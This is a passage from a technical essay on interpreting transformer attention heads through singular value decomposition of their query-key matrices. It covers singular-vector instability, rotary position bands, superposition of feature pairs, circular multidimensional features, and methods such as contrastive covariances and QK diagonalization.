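In the last row, the head keeps the two pairs apart almost perfectly, with wanted scores of 3 and cross scores of 0.01. But the decomposition gives two directions that each mix the pairs equally. One is the sum of "Mary" and "aunt's name", and the other is their difference. If only the "Mary" pair is present, its score of 3 splits into terms of 1.505 and 1.495. If both pairs are present, the whole score of 6.02 comes from the first direction. Counting the large terms therefore gives the wrong number of features in both cases.

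Yu, Wang and Samworth (2014), in *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians*, give a general bound on this instability. If a disturbance F changes the matrix, the sine of the angle by which the k-th singular vector turns is at most

2(2σ_1 + ‖F‖)‖F‖ / min(σ_{k−1}² − σ_k², σ_k² − σ_{k+1}²).

The denominator is the smaller of the gaps between the squared singular value and its neighbors. For the first singular vector, only the gap below counts. In the second row of the table, the bound is 0.20 and the actual sine is 0.10. In the third row, the bound exceeds 1, so it does not constrain the sine.

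A head with many directions cannot have large gaps between all neighboring singular values. When H = 64, the average gap is at most 1/63 of the largest singular value. *Davis-Kahan Theorem under a moderate gap condition* (2025) calculates that, for eigenvectors of symmetric matrices, the classical theorem guarantees an error below 0.01 only if the gap is about 157 times the disturbance. By that standard, an average gap in a 64-dimensional head allows a disturbance of at most 0.01% of the largest singular value.

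These guarantees cover the worst case, and most disturbances have smaller effects. The bound in the version of Wedin's theorem in *Spectral Methods for Data Science* (2020) depends only on how the disturbance acts on the singular vectors in question, so a change to Ω that acts mostly on other directions may leave those vectors nearly fixed.

An analyst can compute the gaps between singular values from the weights, but also needs to estimate the size of F. For models with public training checkpoints, such as the Pythia family, an analyst can compare Ω at two late checkpoints. If a singular vector rotates a lot between them while the head's attention hardly changes, its direction is an artifact of the decomposition, and a label for it means little.

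The plane spanned by two tied singular vectors can be stable even when the individual vectors are not. The theorem of Yu and colleagues also applies to a group of neighboring singular vectors, and then only the gaps between the group and the rest of the spectrum matter. In every row of the table, the top two left vectors span exactly the plane of "Mary" and "aunt's name". Reporting a near-tied group as one subspace is therefore safer. Identifying the features within it requires other evidence, such as tokens that contain one feature without the other.

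### Position

GPT-2 adds a position vector to each token's embedding, so position enters the residual stream like any other information and each head has a single Ω. According to Karypis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *LeRoPE*, rotary position embeddings (RoPE) have since become the standard choice. RoPE acts inside the head. It divides the H coordinates of each query and key into H/2 pairs, called bands, and rotates each band by an angle proportional to the token's position. Band j turns by

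ω_j = b^(−2j/H) radians per token, for j = 0, 1, …, H/2 − 1,

where the base b is often 10,000. The fastest band completes a turn about every six tokens, while the slowest takes tens of thousands.

Let R_p be the combined rotation at position p. For a query at position p and a key at position p', the score is

(R_p W_Q r)^T (R_p' W_K s) = r^T W_Q^T R_(p'−p) W_K s.

The two rotations combine into one that depends only on the distance d = p − p'. The head therefore has a separate matrix Ω_d for each distance, each with its own singular value decomposition. The original Ω is Ω_0, the matrix for a token attending to itself.

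The made-up head shows how this can undermine a label. With strengths of 3 and 2 and H = 2, its two dimensions form a single band. At distance zero, a "Mary" query gives "after Mary" a score of 3. Once the band has made a quarter turn, the same query gives "after Mary" a score of 0 and an aunt's name a score of 3. The singular values are still 3 and 2, and the top left singular vector is still "Mary", but its partner on the key side is now the aunt's name. At an eighth of a turn, the partner is an equal mixture of the two.

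A model can limit this problem by using slow bands for pairs whose match should not depend on distance. Franco and colleagues tested this in a toy model with five bands and a context of 16 tokens. Three pairs had fixed targets. A fourth had a target that varied with distance d as cos(0.398d), matching the speed of the second-fastest band. After training, the features of the three fixed pairs lay in the three slowest bands, and those of the fourth lay in the second-fastest band. All four pairs lined up with singular vectors of Ω_0.

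Decomposing Ω_0 alone identifies the fourth pair correctly but does not show the distances at which the pair matters. At a distance of four tokens, the pair's band has made about a quarter turn, so the pair's target is close to zero. Even in such a short context, some of the slower bands turn far. Over 15 tokens the slowest band turns 22 degrees, but the third slowest turns 136 degrees, enough to reverse the sign of a pair stored only in that band.

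Trained models also favor slow bands. In *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?*, Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024) measured the average length of each band's part of the queries and keys in Gemma 7B. The slowest bands dominated in every layer. Some heads instead relied on the fastest bands, and these heads attended by position, for example to the previous token. The researchers suspect that the slow bands carry meaning, and prove that such channels cannot stay reliable over arbitrarily long contexts, because even a slow band eventually rotates.

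Wu, Liu and Jadbabaie (2026), in *How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage*, found a similar concentration in Qwen2.5-1.5B, which was absent before training and stable across prompts. But they warn against treating slow bands as free of position. They trained small networks on sequences in which information persisted over blocks of 32 to 2,048 tokens. The networks used slower bands for longer blocks, with frequency roughly inversely proportional to block length. A slow band may therefore encode position on a larger scale.

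Learned rotation speeds suggest that models use slow bands for both content and position. When Karypis and colleagues trained the speeds along with the other parameters in language models of up to 2.5 billion parameters, the slowest bands nearly stopped rotating. However, one band with a period of about 2.2 times the training length made a large, almost purely positional contribution to the scores. A singular direction in slow bands may therefore still depend on position.

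A more direct check uses only the weights. For a singular direction of Ω_0, an analyst can compute

u_k^T Ω_d v_k / σ_k

at a range of distances. This ratio is 1 at d = 0. If it stays near 1 over the distances at which the head usually attends, the pair of directions keeps its meaning there. If it falls or changes sign, any label needs a range of distances attached. Splitting the ratio by band shows which rotations are responsible, but the code has to pair the coordinates correctly. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) notes that all four models it examined pair coordinate j with coordinate j + H/2, not with its neighbor.

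Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, avoid decomposing a separate matrix for every distance. They replace each residual vector r with a vector r' whose unrotated query equals the rotated query of r, and do the same for keys. Ω_0 alone then gives the correct scores. This requires W_Q and W_K to have full rank and to be numerically well behaved, which they confirmed for GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2 2B. The method saves computation but moves the dependence on position into the token vectors, so the same feature at two positions becomes two different vectors, which can have different components along u_k.

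Rotation can also create the ties described above. If a pair has a band to itself and its unrotated query and key point the same way there, its singular value at distance d is σ|cos(ω_j d)|. As the distance grows, this value can fall below that of a weaker pair in a slower band. Near the crossing, the two values are almost tied, and the decomposition of Ω_d may mix the pairs even if the decomposition of Ω_0 separated them. Analysts should therefore check the gaps between singular values at each distance, and match directions between distances by their vectors instead of their rank.

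## What a head does with more feature pairs than dimensions

Correlated features, tied singular values and rotation can mix feature pairs together in a head's singular directions even when the head has a dimension for every pair. When the number of pairs P exceeds the head dimension H, the head must mix or lose some of them, because Ω has at most H singular directions. It could ignore the surplus pairs, put them all on one direction, or spread the overlap across all of its directions. Two toy experiments give evidence about which of these training produces.

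### Strong pairs keep a direction, weak pairs share one

In an appendix to their paper, Franco and colleagues tested their toy model with a head too small for the number of feature pairs. One set of runs used N = 20 features, D = 10, H = 5 and between 5 and 10 pairs of interest. The other doubled these to N = 40, D = 20, H = 10 and between 10 and 20 pairs. Each pair's target is one lower than the previous pair's, so the pairs have a strict ranking.

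To the researchers' surprise, the strongest pairs still lined up with one singular direction each, while the pairs with the lowest targets mainly shared the one with the smallest singular value. If the pattern were exact, in a head with five dimensions and ten pairs, four pairs would each have their own direction and the other six would share the fifth. With ten dimensions and 20 pairs, nine would have their own direction and 11 would share the tenth.

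Franco and colleagues point out that the head cannot distinguish features that share a direction, and may match a query-side feature from one pair with a key-side feature from another. But most singular directions still represent a single pair. They expect a score to still break down into a few large terms, though less reliably. They call the study preliminary and say the question needs more work.

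If this pattern held in larger heads, the single-direction reading would fail in a fairly benign way. A 64-dimensional head with 100 pairs would have 63 directions that each stand for one pair and one that mixes the other 37. This is a large extrapolation from heads with five and ten dimensions.

The published grids show cosines as shades, without numbers, so it is unclear how closely the weak features follow the shared direction. If the features were perpendicular to each other, their squared cosines with a singular vector would add up to at most 1, so six of them could have a typical cosine of at most 0.41. All six cosines could be close to 1 only if the features lay along nearly the same line, which would make them hard for the autoencoder to tell apart.

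In both sets of runs, the head and the residual stream also run out of dimensions at the same time. H is half of D, and P pairs involve 2P features, so when P exceeds H, 2P exceeds D and the features of interest can no longer all be perpendicular in the residual stream. The weak pairs may therefore overlap because of the residual stream's limit rather than the head's. A run with H = 5 and D = 40 would separate the two causes.

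The head in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* avoids this problem in some runs. A query token carries two hidden lists whose entries are +1 or −1, and the head has to find the one token out of 16 that carries the same lists, then copy its label. Each entry acts as a feature pair, so P is the combined length of the lists. Query and key tokens store the entries along different random directions, which stay fixed during training. The model has D = 32, and P goes up to 12 in the runs with H = 8. Key tokens in those runs need at most 22 directions, 12 for the entries and ten for the labels. These fit in 32 dimensions, so only the head has too few dimensions.

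The entries mixed when P exceeded H, but the heads still found the right label 99% of the time. In a version with normally distributed numbers instead of signs, accuracy was about 85% at H = 8. The paper gives a single accuracy figure for all list lengths, so crowding may not be the only cause of the drop.

All entries matter equally in this task, and the overlap isn't confined to a small group of them. This is consistent with the idea that the ranking of the targets determines which pairs overlap, but the two experiments differ in too many other ways to establish it.

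Franco and colleagues did not test equal targets, another ratio of H to D, or more than one head. Extra heads could change the outcome because a layer can divide its feature pairs among them. *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) gives constructions that limit interference in this way.

### What low-rank approximation would predict

If the features are perpendicular, the ideal matrix Σ T_i x_i y_i^T has the form of a singular value decomposition. By the Eckart–Young theorem, the rank-H matrix with the smallest squared error then keeps only the H strongest pairs. With ten pairs and five dimensions, the five strongest pairs would each have their own direction and the other five would have none. Elhage and colleagues saw a similar result in their autoencoder when features were dense. In the Transformer Circuits Thread, they compare it to principal component analysis, which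 also keeps only the strongest directions.

The toy head does something else, and squared error does not explain why. Suppose two pairs with targets of 2 and 1 have to share one direction. If the two wanted scores are exactly 2 and 1, the two cross scores must multiply to 2, for the same reason as in the made-up head with H = 1. The squared error is smallest, at 4, when both cross scores have size √2. Dropping the weaker pair gives an error of only 1, and giving that pair any part of the direction raises the error above 1.

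However, when the targets are close together, sharing a direction gives only slightly more squared error than dropping the weaker pair. Franco and colleagues set the target of pair i to "1 + the number of features − i". If this means the number of pairs, and numbering starts at 0, ten pairs have targets from 11 down to 2. If it means all 20 features, the targets run from 21 down to 12. The fifth and sixth pairs then have targets of either 7 and 6 or 17 and 16. If these two pairs share a direction equally, so that all four combinations get the same score, the error is at least 19% higher than from dropping the weaker pair in the first case and 7% higher in the second. If the targets were equal, sharing, dropping and every mixture in between would give the same error.

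A small additional pressure could therefore be enough to favour sharing. Franco and colleagues do not identify one, and no run of their model has tested the candidates below. These are conjectures, which small calculations can make more or less plausible.

### Opposite ends of one direction

Two pairs that share a direction interfere less if they lie at opposite ends of it. If x_1 and y_1 give positive readings and x_2 and y_2 give negative ones, both wanted scores are positive and both cross scores are negative. A query with x_1 therefore reduces attention to y_2.

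Squared error penalizes a cross score of −1.41 as much as one of 1.41. With softmax, the negative score is less harmful, because a token with a very low score gets little attention, as a token that doesn't match should. Suppose one query contains only x_1 and another only x_2, and each has three candidate keys, one with y_1, one with y_2 and one with neither. The last column of the table gives the attention loss above its minimum, summed over the two queries.

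| Use of the single direction | Wanted scores | Cross scores | Squared error | Excess attention loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker pair dropped | 2 and 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.12 |
| Same end | 2 and 1 | 1.41 | 4 | 0.34 |
| Opposite ends | 2 and 1 | −1.41 | 4 | 0.19 |
| Opposite ends, weaker pair reduced | 2 and 0.25 | −0.71 | 1.56 | 0.07 |

The arrangement in the last row has a higher squared error than dropping the weaker pair, but a lower value of the loss that the head trains on. It works because an x_2 query can attend to y_2 partly by giving y_1 a low score. If the keys with y_1 and y_2 were the only candidates, a single direction could reproduce both target attention patterns exactly.

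This trick works only if tokens with y_1 rarely contain y_2, for example because the two features stand for different words. In Franco and colleagues' toy model, features occur independently, so a token with y_1 is as likely as any other to contain y_2, and avoiding y_1 helps little on average.

Signs can also separate only two pairs. Among three pairs on one line, at least two are at the same end, so their cross scores are positive. A query gives its highest score to the key with the highest reading if its own reading is positive, and to the key with the lowest reading if its own is negative. If six pairs depended on one direction alone, and all six keys were candidates, at least four of the queries would score some wrong key at least as high as the right one.

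In more than one dimension, softmax can make sharing worthwhile in other ways. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* suggests that softmax's "winner-takes-all" behavior lets the head compress the lists. For example, a head might have to match three entries, each +1 or −1, in two dimensions. Each of the eight combinations occurs once among the keys, and the scores are large enough for the best key to get all the attention.

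- If the head ignores one entry, two keys tie for every query, and the right one gets half the attention.
- The head can instead discard the direction (1, 1, 1), along which all three entries are equal. Six combinations then land on the corners of a regular hexagon, where each scores highest with itself. The other two, (1, 1, 1) and (−1, −1, −1), land in the center, and their queries spread attention evenly. On average, the right key gets 78% of the attention.

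Both heads have the same squared error, so a preference for sharing would have to come from softmax.

A plot of signed cosines would show whether the weak pairs in the experiment use opposite ends of a direction. Franco and colleagues plot absolute cosines because the sign of a singular vector is arbitrary. But reversing u_k and v_k reverses the sign for every feature on that direction, so features at the same end stay together. Their code is public, so the signed plot should be easy to make.

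### How often features occur, and whether they can move

Sharing also adds little error on average if the cross combinations are rare. In the example with targets of 2 and 1, exact sharing gives a squared error of 2 on each cross combination, while dropping the weaker pair gives a squared error of 1 on that pair. Sharing therefore has the lower average squared error if each cross combination is less than a quarter as common as the weaker pair. Text may meet this condition, since a feature and its partner may well appear in the same context more often than two unrelated features do. The toy model does not meet it, because its features are independent and equally common, which makes all four combinations equally frequent however rare the features are.

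The features in the toy model are actually common, and this could favor sharing for a different reason, because errors from the many query-side features on a token combine. Let e_ij be the error in the score of query-side feature i with key-side feature j. Suppose the tokens are independent and the head can read each feature's strength without interference. The expected squared error in the difference between two keys' scores is then proportional to

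Σ_ij e_ij² + κ Σ_j (Σ_i e_ij)²,

where κ is the square of a feature's average strength divided by the variance of its strength. In the κ term, errors for the same key-side feature can cancel. The key side has no such term, because softmax ignores whatever all keys have in common. κ is 0.64 at the default p of 0.52 and only 0.04 at p = 0.05.

With targets of 2 and 1 and one direction, dropping the weaker pair now gives a loss of 1.64, while the best matrix gives 1.33. That matrix gives y_2 a score of 0.46 with x_1, although the target is zero. The head barely detects x_2, but x_2 is present about half the time, so y_2's score should be higher on average. A reading that is usually positive can provide this average increase for many weak pairs at once. This would put the weak pairs at the same end of a direction, whereas features that exclude one another tend to be at opposite ends. The signed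 cosines would therefore help distinguish these explanations.

The calculation also suggests that common features are only part of the explanation. With targets of 3, 2 and 1 and two directions, the weakest key-side feature has a cosine of 0.17 with the weaker right singular vector and 0.09 with the stronger one. It leans towards the smaller singular value, as expected, but only slightly. The effect would nearly vanish if features were rare, and Franco and colleagues do not restate p for these runs.

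The calculations so far have kept the features perpendicular, but training can move them in the toy model. The autoencoder can handle antipodal features, which point in opposite directions. If x_1 and x_2 became antipodal, and y_1 and y_2 did too, a single singular direction would align exactly with both pairs. Overlap is most harmful for the strongest pairs, because errors in their large scores distort attention the most. That could explain why the weak pairs overlap first, and why the residual stream's limited dimensions might matter as much as the head's.

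One could test this by freezing the features and training only the head, as Franco and colleagues did in their experiment on stretched features. Some kinds of sharing don't require movement, because the head that matched lists compressed them along directions that never moved.

### Weight superposition and interference between stored pairs

Pairs can interfere even if no direction is especially crowded. Suppose a head stores P pairs as Ω = Σ_i T_i x_i y_i^T, with features of length 1. The score of any query-side feature x_k with any key-side feature y_l is

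x_k^T Ω y_l = Σ_i T_i (x_k·x_i)(y_i·y_l).

Each stored pair contributes its strength multiplied by two overlaps, one on the query side and one on the key side, to the attention score, so it contributes nothing if either overlap is zero. In the tilted three-dimensional head, the "Mary" pair gave an unrelated aunt's name a score of 3 × 1 × 0.6 = 1.8. Chris Olah described the general form of this rule in Anthropic's May 2023 notes and called the phenomenon weight superposition. When a network squeezes two sets of features into fewer dimensions, it also squeezes together the ideal weights between them.

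A head might be able to hold many more pairs than dimensions by spreading them out, because the overlaps multiply. Random directions in 64 dimensions have a typical overlap of 1/8, so a stored pair adds about 1/64 of its strength to an unrelated combination. With 256 equally strong pairs, the total interference on one combination is typically about a quarter of a wanted score. That interference would probably be tolerable if few features were present at once. But with the pairs spread out, singular vectors would be unlikely to match any feature closely, and the single-direction reading would fail across the whole head instead of on one direction.

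Franco and colleagues' toy head did not spread its pairs out like this, but it had at most twice as many pairs as dimensions, and the pairs' targets were ranked. Either condition may not hold in a language model.

Interference between weights can also be useful. Two negative overlaps multiply to a positive number, so two pairs at opposite ends of a direction raise each other's wanted scores. If both have a target of 2, adding their two pieces gives a matrix of strength 4, twice what either pair needs. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, describe the same situation for two features that a network has to double. Both features can use a single weight of 2 if they are at opposite ends of one dimension. Olah and colleagues conclude that a network may not simply add the weights its separate tasks require, and may sometimes do something closer to taking the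 largest.

Whether features share weights depends on which weights one examines. *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (2025) examines individual parameters and finds no sharing in the original autoencoder, because each parameter serves one feature even though the features overlap. It therefore studies sharing in a network with ten inputs and five hidden units, trained to output random mixtures of its inputs. Olah and colleagues instead examine the effective weight between each pair of features, and by that measure the original autoencoder already has weight superposition. In an attention head, the scores x_k^T Ω y_l correspond to these effective weights.

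Olah and colleagues call the unwanted entries in such a table interference weights. These describe real connections in the trained network, but the network gains nothing from them. Researchers can identify them by comparing each weight with its ideal value, or by removing a weight and seeing whether the loss rises.

The two methods can give different results. In the last row of the sign table, both cross scores are −0.71 and their target is zero, so both look like interference when compared with the ideal. But removing the score between x_2 and y_1 raises the excess loss from 0.07 to 0.09, because that score reduced the x_2 query's attention to the wrong key. Removing the score between x_1 and y_2 lowers the excess loss to 0.05. Judged by effect on the loss, only the score between x_1 and y_2 is interference.

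Retraining can also help distinguish real weights from interference. When Olah and colleagues trained two copies of a network with 100 features in 20 dimensions from different random starts, the real weights were clearly positive in both copies, while the interference weights were unrelated between copies. The same comparison could help sort the cross scores of a toy head, although cross scores that lower the loss would presumably also recur.

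Separating real scores from interference is much harder in a language model. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) hypothesizes that a single head can contain several attention units, and warns that interference among them can make the head's attention pattern misleading. Discarding small scores is unreliable, since Olah and colleagues found that real and interference weights overlapped in size in a more complex toy network with 128 features in 16 dimensions. Testing each score by removing it would be more principled, but a single head would require about 600 million tests with the GPT-2 small dictionaries.

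## Features that occupy several singular directions

Some features need several dimensions, so they occupy several singular directions even when the head has dimensions to spare. The directions within such a feature overlap because they represent the same feature, whereas the overlap between the single-direction features discussed so far came from a shortage of dimensions. From the weights alone, a multidimensional feature can look just like a set of unrelated features sharing too few dimensions.

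### Features that do not split

Any two features can be combined and called a two-dimensional feature, so a useful definition has to exclude such cases. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) call a feature reducible if rotating and shifting its coordinates can split them into two parts in one of two ways. Either the parts are statistically independent, as the latitude and longitude of a place name might be, or the feature is a mixture of cases that never occur together, one of which needs fewer dimensions, as a separate direction for each breed of dog would be. A feature that can't be split in either way is irreducible. An irreducible feature of two or more dimensions is called "wide" for short.

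The days of the week are the best-known example. Suppose a model places them at equal angles around a circle, so that each day has coordinates cos θ and sin θ. The coordinates are uncorrelated but not independent, since a cosine of 1 forces the sine to be 0, and no rotation of the circle makes them independent. Taken literally, the mixture condition would split even this feature, because a line through two of the seven points needs only one dimension. Engels and colleagues therefore use two graded scores in practice. One is the smallest mutual information between the two parts over all rotations, and the other is the largest share of the points that fits in a narrow band around a line.

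They grouped the entries of Bloom's GPT-2 small dictionaries by direction and found the days of the week, the months of the year and the years of the 20th century each arranged in a circle, in the right order. Out of 1,000 groups ranked on a combination of the two scores, the days came ninth, the months 28th and the years 15th.

A circle could still be a by-product that the model never uses. To test this, Engels and colleagues gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". They replaced the day's position on the circle with another day's and set the rest of that token's activation to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the token's whole activation vector. When they moved the point to many other places in the plane, Mistral's answer depended on the angle. The angle depends on both coordinates, so this is good evidence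 that the model uses the two dimensions together. But the evidence covers very few features, and the researchers do not know why their search found so few interpretable ones.

### A wide feature in the singular value decomposition

Suppose a head has to attend to whichever earlier token names the same day as the query token. Let x_1 and x_2 be perpendicular query-side directions for the cosine and the sine, and y_1 and y_2 the matching key-side directions. With Ω = x_1 y_1^T + x_2 y_2^T, a query at angle α gives a key at angle β the score

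cos α cos β + sin α sin β = cos(α − β),

which is highest when the days agree. The table shows the two terms for a Tuesday query, with Monday at angle zero.

| Key token | Cosine term | Sine term | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0.62 | 0.00 | 0.62 |
| Tuesday | 0.39 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Wednesday | −0.14 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Thursday | −0.56 | 0.34 | −0.22 |
| Friday | −0.56 | −0.34 | −0.90 |
| Saturday | −0.14 | −0.76 | −0.90 |
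| Sunday | 0.39 | −0.61 | −0.22 |

Monday scores highest on the cosine term alone, where Tuesday ties with Sunday, and Wednesday scores highest on the sine term alone. Tuesday scores highest only when the two terms are added, so neither singular direction has a meaning of its own.

The two singular values here are equal, so the decomposition could return any rotation of these directions. If the head instead weighted the cosine twice as heavily as the sine, the singular vectors would be stable, but each term would still be uninterpretable on its own. A feature can therefore span several singular directions even when their singular values are clearly separated.

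The head can also use the same plane for a different rule. If it rotates the key side by one seventh of a turn, it attends to the next day instead of the same one. This rotation changes only how the left and right singular vectors are paired, so the singular values and the two planes stay the same.

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) describes heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku that use such a rotation to help predict line breaks in fixed-width text. The model represents the number of characters in the current line, from 1 to 150, as a curve that lies almost entirely in six dimensions. It represents the width of the previous line as another curve. The QK matrix of a "boundary head" rotates the curves so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width, and the head attends to the previous line break when the current line is almost full. If count and width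 each had only one dimension, the attention score would be their product, which would keep growing with the count instead of peaking near the limit.

Their result also shows that a feature spanning several directions is easy to miss. A linear readout of the character count reaches an R² of 0.985, which looks like strong support for a single direction.

Wide features use up a head's capacity faster than narrow ones. Ten features that each need six dimensions would nearly fill a 64-dimensional head.

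### Contrastive covariances

A feature may need several dimensions, so it is useful to measure how many it occupies in a head. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* does this for features that a researcher specifies in advance. In the paper's toy task, a head matches tokens on two hidden lists, and the method works as follows for the first list.

1. Take a query vector q = W_Q r.
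2. Construct a positive key, whose first list matches the query's, and a negative key, whose first list does not. Give both keys the same second list, drawn at random.
3. Average the H by H matrix q k^T over many examples, once with the positive keys and once with the negative keys. Call the averages C⁺ and C⁻.
4. Subtract them to get ΔC = C⁺ − C⁻.
5. Take the singular value decomposition of ΔC. The feature's rank is the number of singular values needed to reach 99% of the sum of their squares. The corresponding left singular vectors span the feature's subspace among the queries, and the right ones span its subspace among the keys.

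The paper proves that the subtraction isolates the first list. Let the columns of X_1 and Y_1 be the directions that store its entries in query and key tokens. Then

ΔC = W_Q X_1 S Y_1^T W_K^T,

where S is the average product of the query's list with a matching list, minus the average product with a non-matching one. The second list contributes equally to C⁺ and C⁻, so it cancels. The proof assumes that the lists are independent and average to zero, and that the keys carry no trace of the label that the head has to copy. It also ignores noise. For lists of random signs, S is a multiple of the identity, so the rank of ΔC is the length of the list unless the head discards some entries.

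ΔC shows where the feature lies among the queries and keys, which is different from what it adds to the score. A head could store the list in some dimensions of its queries and in perpendicular dimensions of its keys, making ΔC large even though a match would not change the score. The trace of ΔC, the sum of its diagonal entries, would be zero in this case because it equals the average score of the positive keys minus that of the negative keys.

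Another weakness of the 99% rule is that the number of singular values needed to reach 99% depends partly on an arbitrary choice of coordinates. Changing the coordinates of queries and keys by an invertible matrix M turns ΔC into M ΔC M^-1, which preserves the exact rank and the trace but can change the singular values.

### What the toy experiments recover, and where they fail

The toy heads had H = 8 with lists of two to six entries, or H = 16 with lists of four to 12 entries. When the two lists had fewer than H entries in total, the method recovered both. For a list of three signs, the projected queries and keys fell on the eight corners of a cube, with matching queries and keys at the same corner.

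An intervention confirmed that the head uses these subspaces. Within the recovered subspaces, the researchers swapped the coordinates of the key that the head should attend to with those of another key. When they did this for both lists, all the attention moved to the other token. Swapping coordinates in random subspaces of the same size had much less effect.

In superposition, when the combined length of the lists exceeds H, the method no longer recovers the true ranks. If a head with eight dimensions kept two six-entry lists in full, their subspaces would have to share at least four dimensions, and an exchange meant for one list would alter the other. The random control also becomes less useful, because random subspaces of the same total size cover nearly the whole key. ΔC cannot reveal interactions between one list in the query and the other in the key, since these average to zero by design.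 The paper finds them by computing the score of every query-side entry with every key-side entry, X^T Ω Y, which requires already knowing the directions.

Even with enough dimensions, the rank does not distinguish one wide feature from several narrow ones. The entries of a list are independent, so a list of three signs is three narrow features that the experimenter has grouped together, yet the method gives it a rank of 3, as it would a single three-dimensional feature. The version of the task with normally distributed numbers has the same limitation, because those numbers are also independent. The toy experiments therefore never test the method on a wide feature that cannot be split into independent parts.

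The paper infers that heads with enough dimensions split the lists into independent components, because X^T Ω Y is then close to diagonal. This inference is incomplete, because X^T Ω Y is also diagonal for the day-matching head, with cosine matching cosine and sine matching sine, but that head's feature does not split.

### Categories and bindings in language models

The paper then applies the method to Llama 3.1-8B Instruct and Qwen 3-4B Instruct. One target is "filter heads", which attend to the items in a list that belong to a requested category. The researchers used 2,000 prompts to select three such heads in Llama, and contrasted items in the requested category with all the others. ΔC had rank 1 in every case for fruits, animals, vehicles, drinks and countries.

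That result is only limited evidence of how many dimensions the head uses for categories. If all the prompts that ask for fruit produce similar query vectors, C⁺ and C⁻ are both close to the same average query times an average key. Their difference is then close to a column times a row, which has rank 1 however many dimensions the head uses. Pooling prompts from many categories into one ΔC would be a better test.

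The interventions are more convincing. Swapping keys' coordinates within the five-dimensional span of the categories moved attention from the requested category to another, far more than the same swap in a random five-dimensional subspace did. Some attention stayed on the requested category, which suggests that these heads also use features that the contrast missed.

The other target is binding, the way a model keeps track of which things go together. The prompts place nine objects in nine labelled boxes and ask which box holds one of them. A model can find the box by its position in the list ("order-ID") or by the identity of the object (the "lexical" mechanism). The researchers isolated order by shuffling the list while always asking about the same object, and isolated identity by comparing each prompt with a copy that asked about a different object. They studied the nine heads in Llama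 that attended to the correct box at least 30% of the time.

The order subspace usually had two or three dimensions, and the lexical subspace nine or ten. Both numbers levelled off as the researchers included more objects. Unlike the category contrasts, the order contrast pools queries for all nine positions, so its rank could have been as high as eight. Nine positions in two or three dimensions must overlap, as the seven days of the week do in a plane. This makes order the paper's best candidate for a wide feature in a language model, although the paper does not run Engels and colleagues' tests on it.

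Exchanging coordinates in either subspace moved some of the attention to another box. Exchanging them in both subspaces moved most of it, while doing so in random subspaces of the same ranks had a negligible effect. The paper repeats the interventions for filter heads and binding in Qwen, but gives ranks only for Llama.

To measure how much of a score these features explain, the researchers split the query into a part in the order subspace, a part of the remainder in the lexical subspace, and the rest. Each part's dot product with a key is its contribution to the score. If the subspaces overlap, the shared part counts toward whichever is removed first. The paper shows this split for only one example, not an average over prompts. In that example, the lexical part contributes more than the order part, which may only reflect its higher rank, and some of the score remains unexplained. A fair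 estimate of the share explained would use differences between tokens' scores.

### Rebuilding attention from matched pairs

Contrastive covariances require a researcher to know what to look for. In 2025, Jermyn and colleagues tried to learn the features automatically with a method called QK diagonalization. One encoder turns a head's query vector into a list of feature strengths, and another does the same for the key vector. The method multiplies each query feature's strength only by that of the matching key feature. The sum of these products, passed through a softmax, should reproduce the head's attention pattern. In the simplest version, each feature has rank 1, so its strength on each side is a single number.

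The singular value decomposition already does this perfectly with H matched pairs. A learned dictionary improves on it only if far fewer than H features are active at once. Jermyn and colleagues struggled to find a set-up that met this condition while keeping the normalized squared error at about 0.25 or below.

However many features the dictionary had, roughly 1,000 of them accounted for nearly all of its effect. These features were for induction, which means copying whatever followed an earlier occurrence of similar text. The other features were dead or rarely active when the dictionary covered one head, and often cancelled out when it covered a whole layer, with half raising the scores and half lowering them. The induction features were usually interpretable. For example, one handled surnames and another handled syllables in words that start with C or K.

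Jermyn and colleagues could not rule out a training problem, but suspected that a reasonable number of rank-1 features may be unable to reproduce attention patterns. They moved on to higher-rank features, where each side has a vector instead of a number and the two vectors interact through a dot product. For example, a single rank-2 feature completely describes the day-matching head, while a sparse rank-1 dictionary would probably need at least one feature per day. The 1,000 induction features might likewise be pieces of a few higher-rank features.

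A year later, Luger and colleagues still suspected that sums of rank-1 heads cannot approximate every real head well. They suggest that most units of attention might fit in two to six dimensions, but that some might need nearly all of a head's dimensions. Their candidate for a unit that needs nearly all of them is a head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that finds content the model has marked as relevant, such as the correct option in a multiple-choice question. The head's activations form one continuous cloud, and its key weights bring together features that are nearly perpendicular in the residual stream. A single shared direction could also explain the second observation, so the rank of this behavior remains uncertain.

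### Scoring every pair of dictionary features

Kamath and colleagues do not require features to come in matched pairs. They use a sparse autoencoder to write the query token's residual vector as a sum of dictionary directions d_i with strengths a_i, and the key token's as a sum of directions d_j with strengths b_j. The score is then

Σ_ij a_i b_j (d_i^T Ω d_j),

plus terms for the autoencoder's constant offset and its errors. The sum is exact once these terms are included, and its largest entries show which pairs drove the score on a particular prompt.

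This can expose relationships that matched pairs would hide. Claude 3.5 Haiku uses two groups of heads when asked whether a banana is yellow. In one group, "yellow" in the query paired with "banana" in the key raises the attention score, while "red" paired with "banana" lowers it. The other group does the reverse. Suppressing a "yellow" feature and adding a "red" one on the query side of these heads changed the model's answer from yes to no.

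The same heads distinguish correct sums from incorrect ones, so they seem to check for agreement in general. The eigenvalues of Ω support this, because they tend to be positive in the first group and negative in the second. A list of feature pairs describes such a head one case at a time and could become very long.

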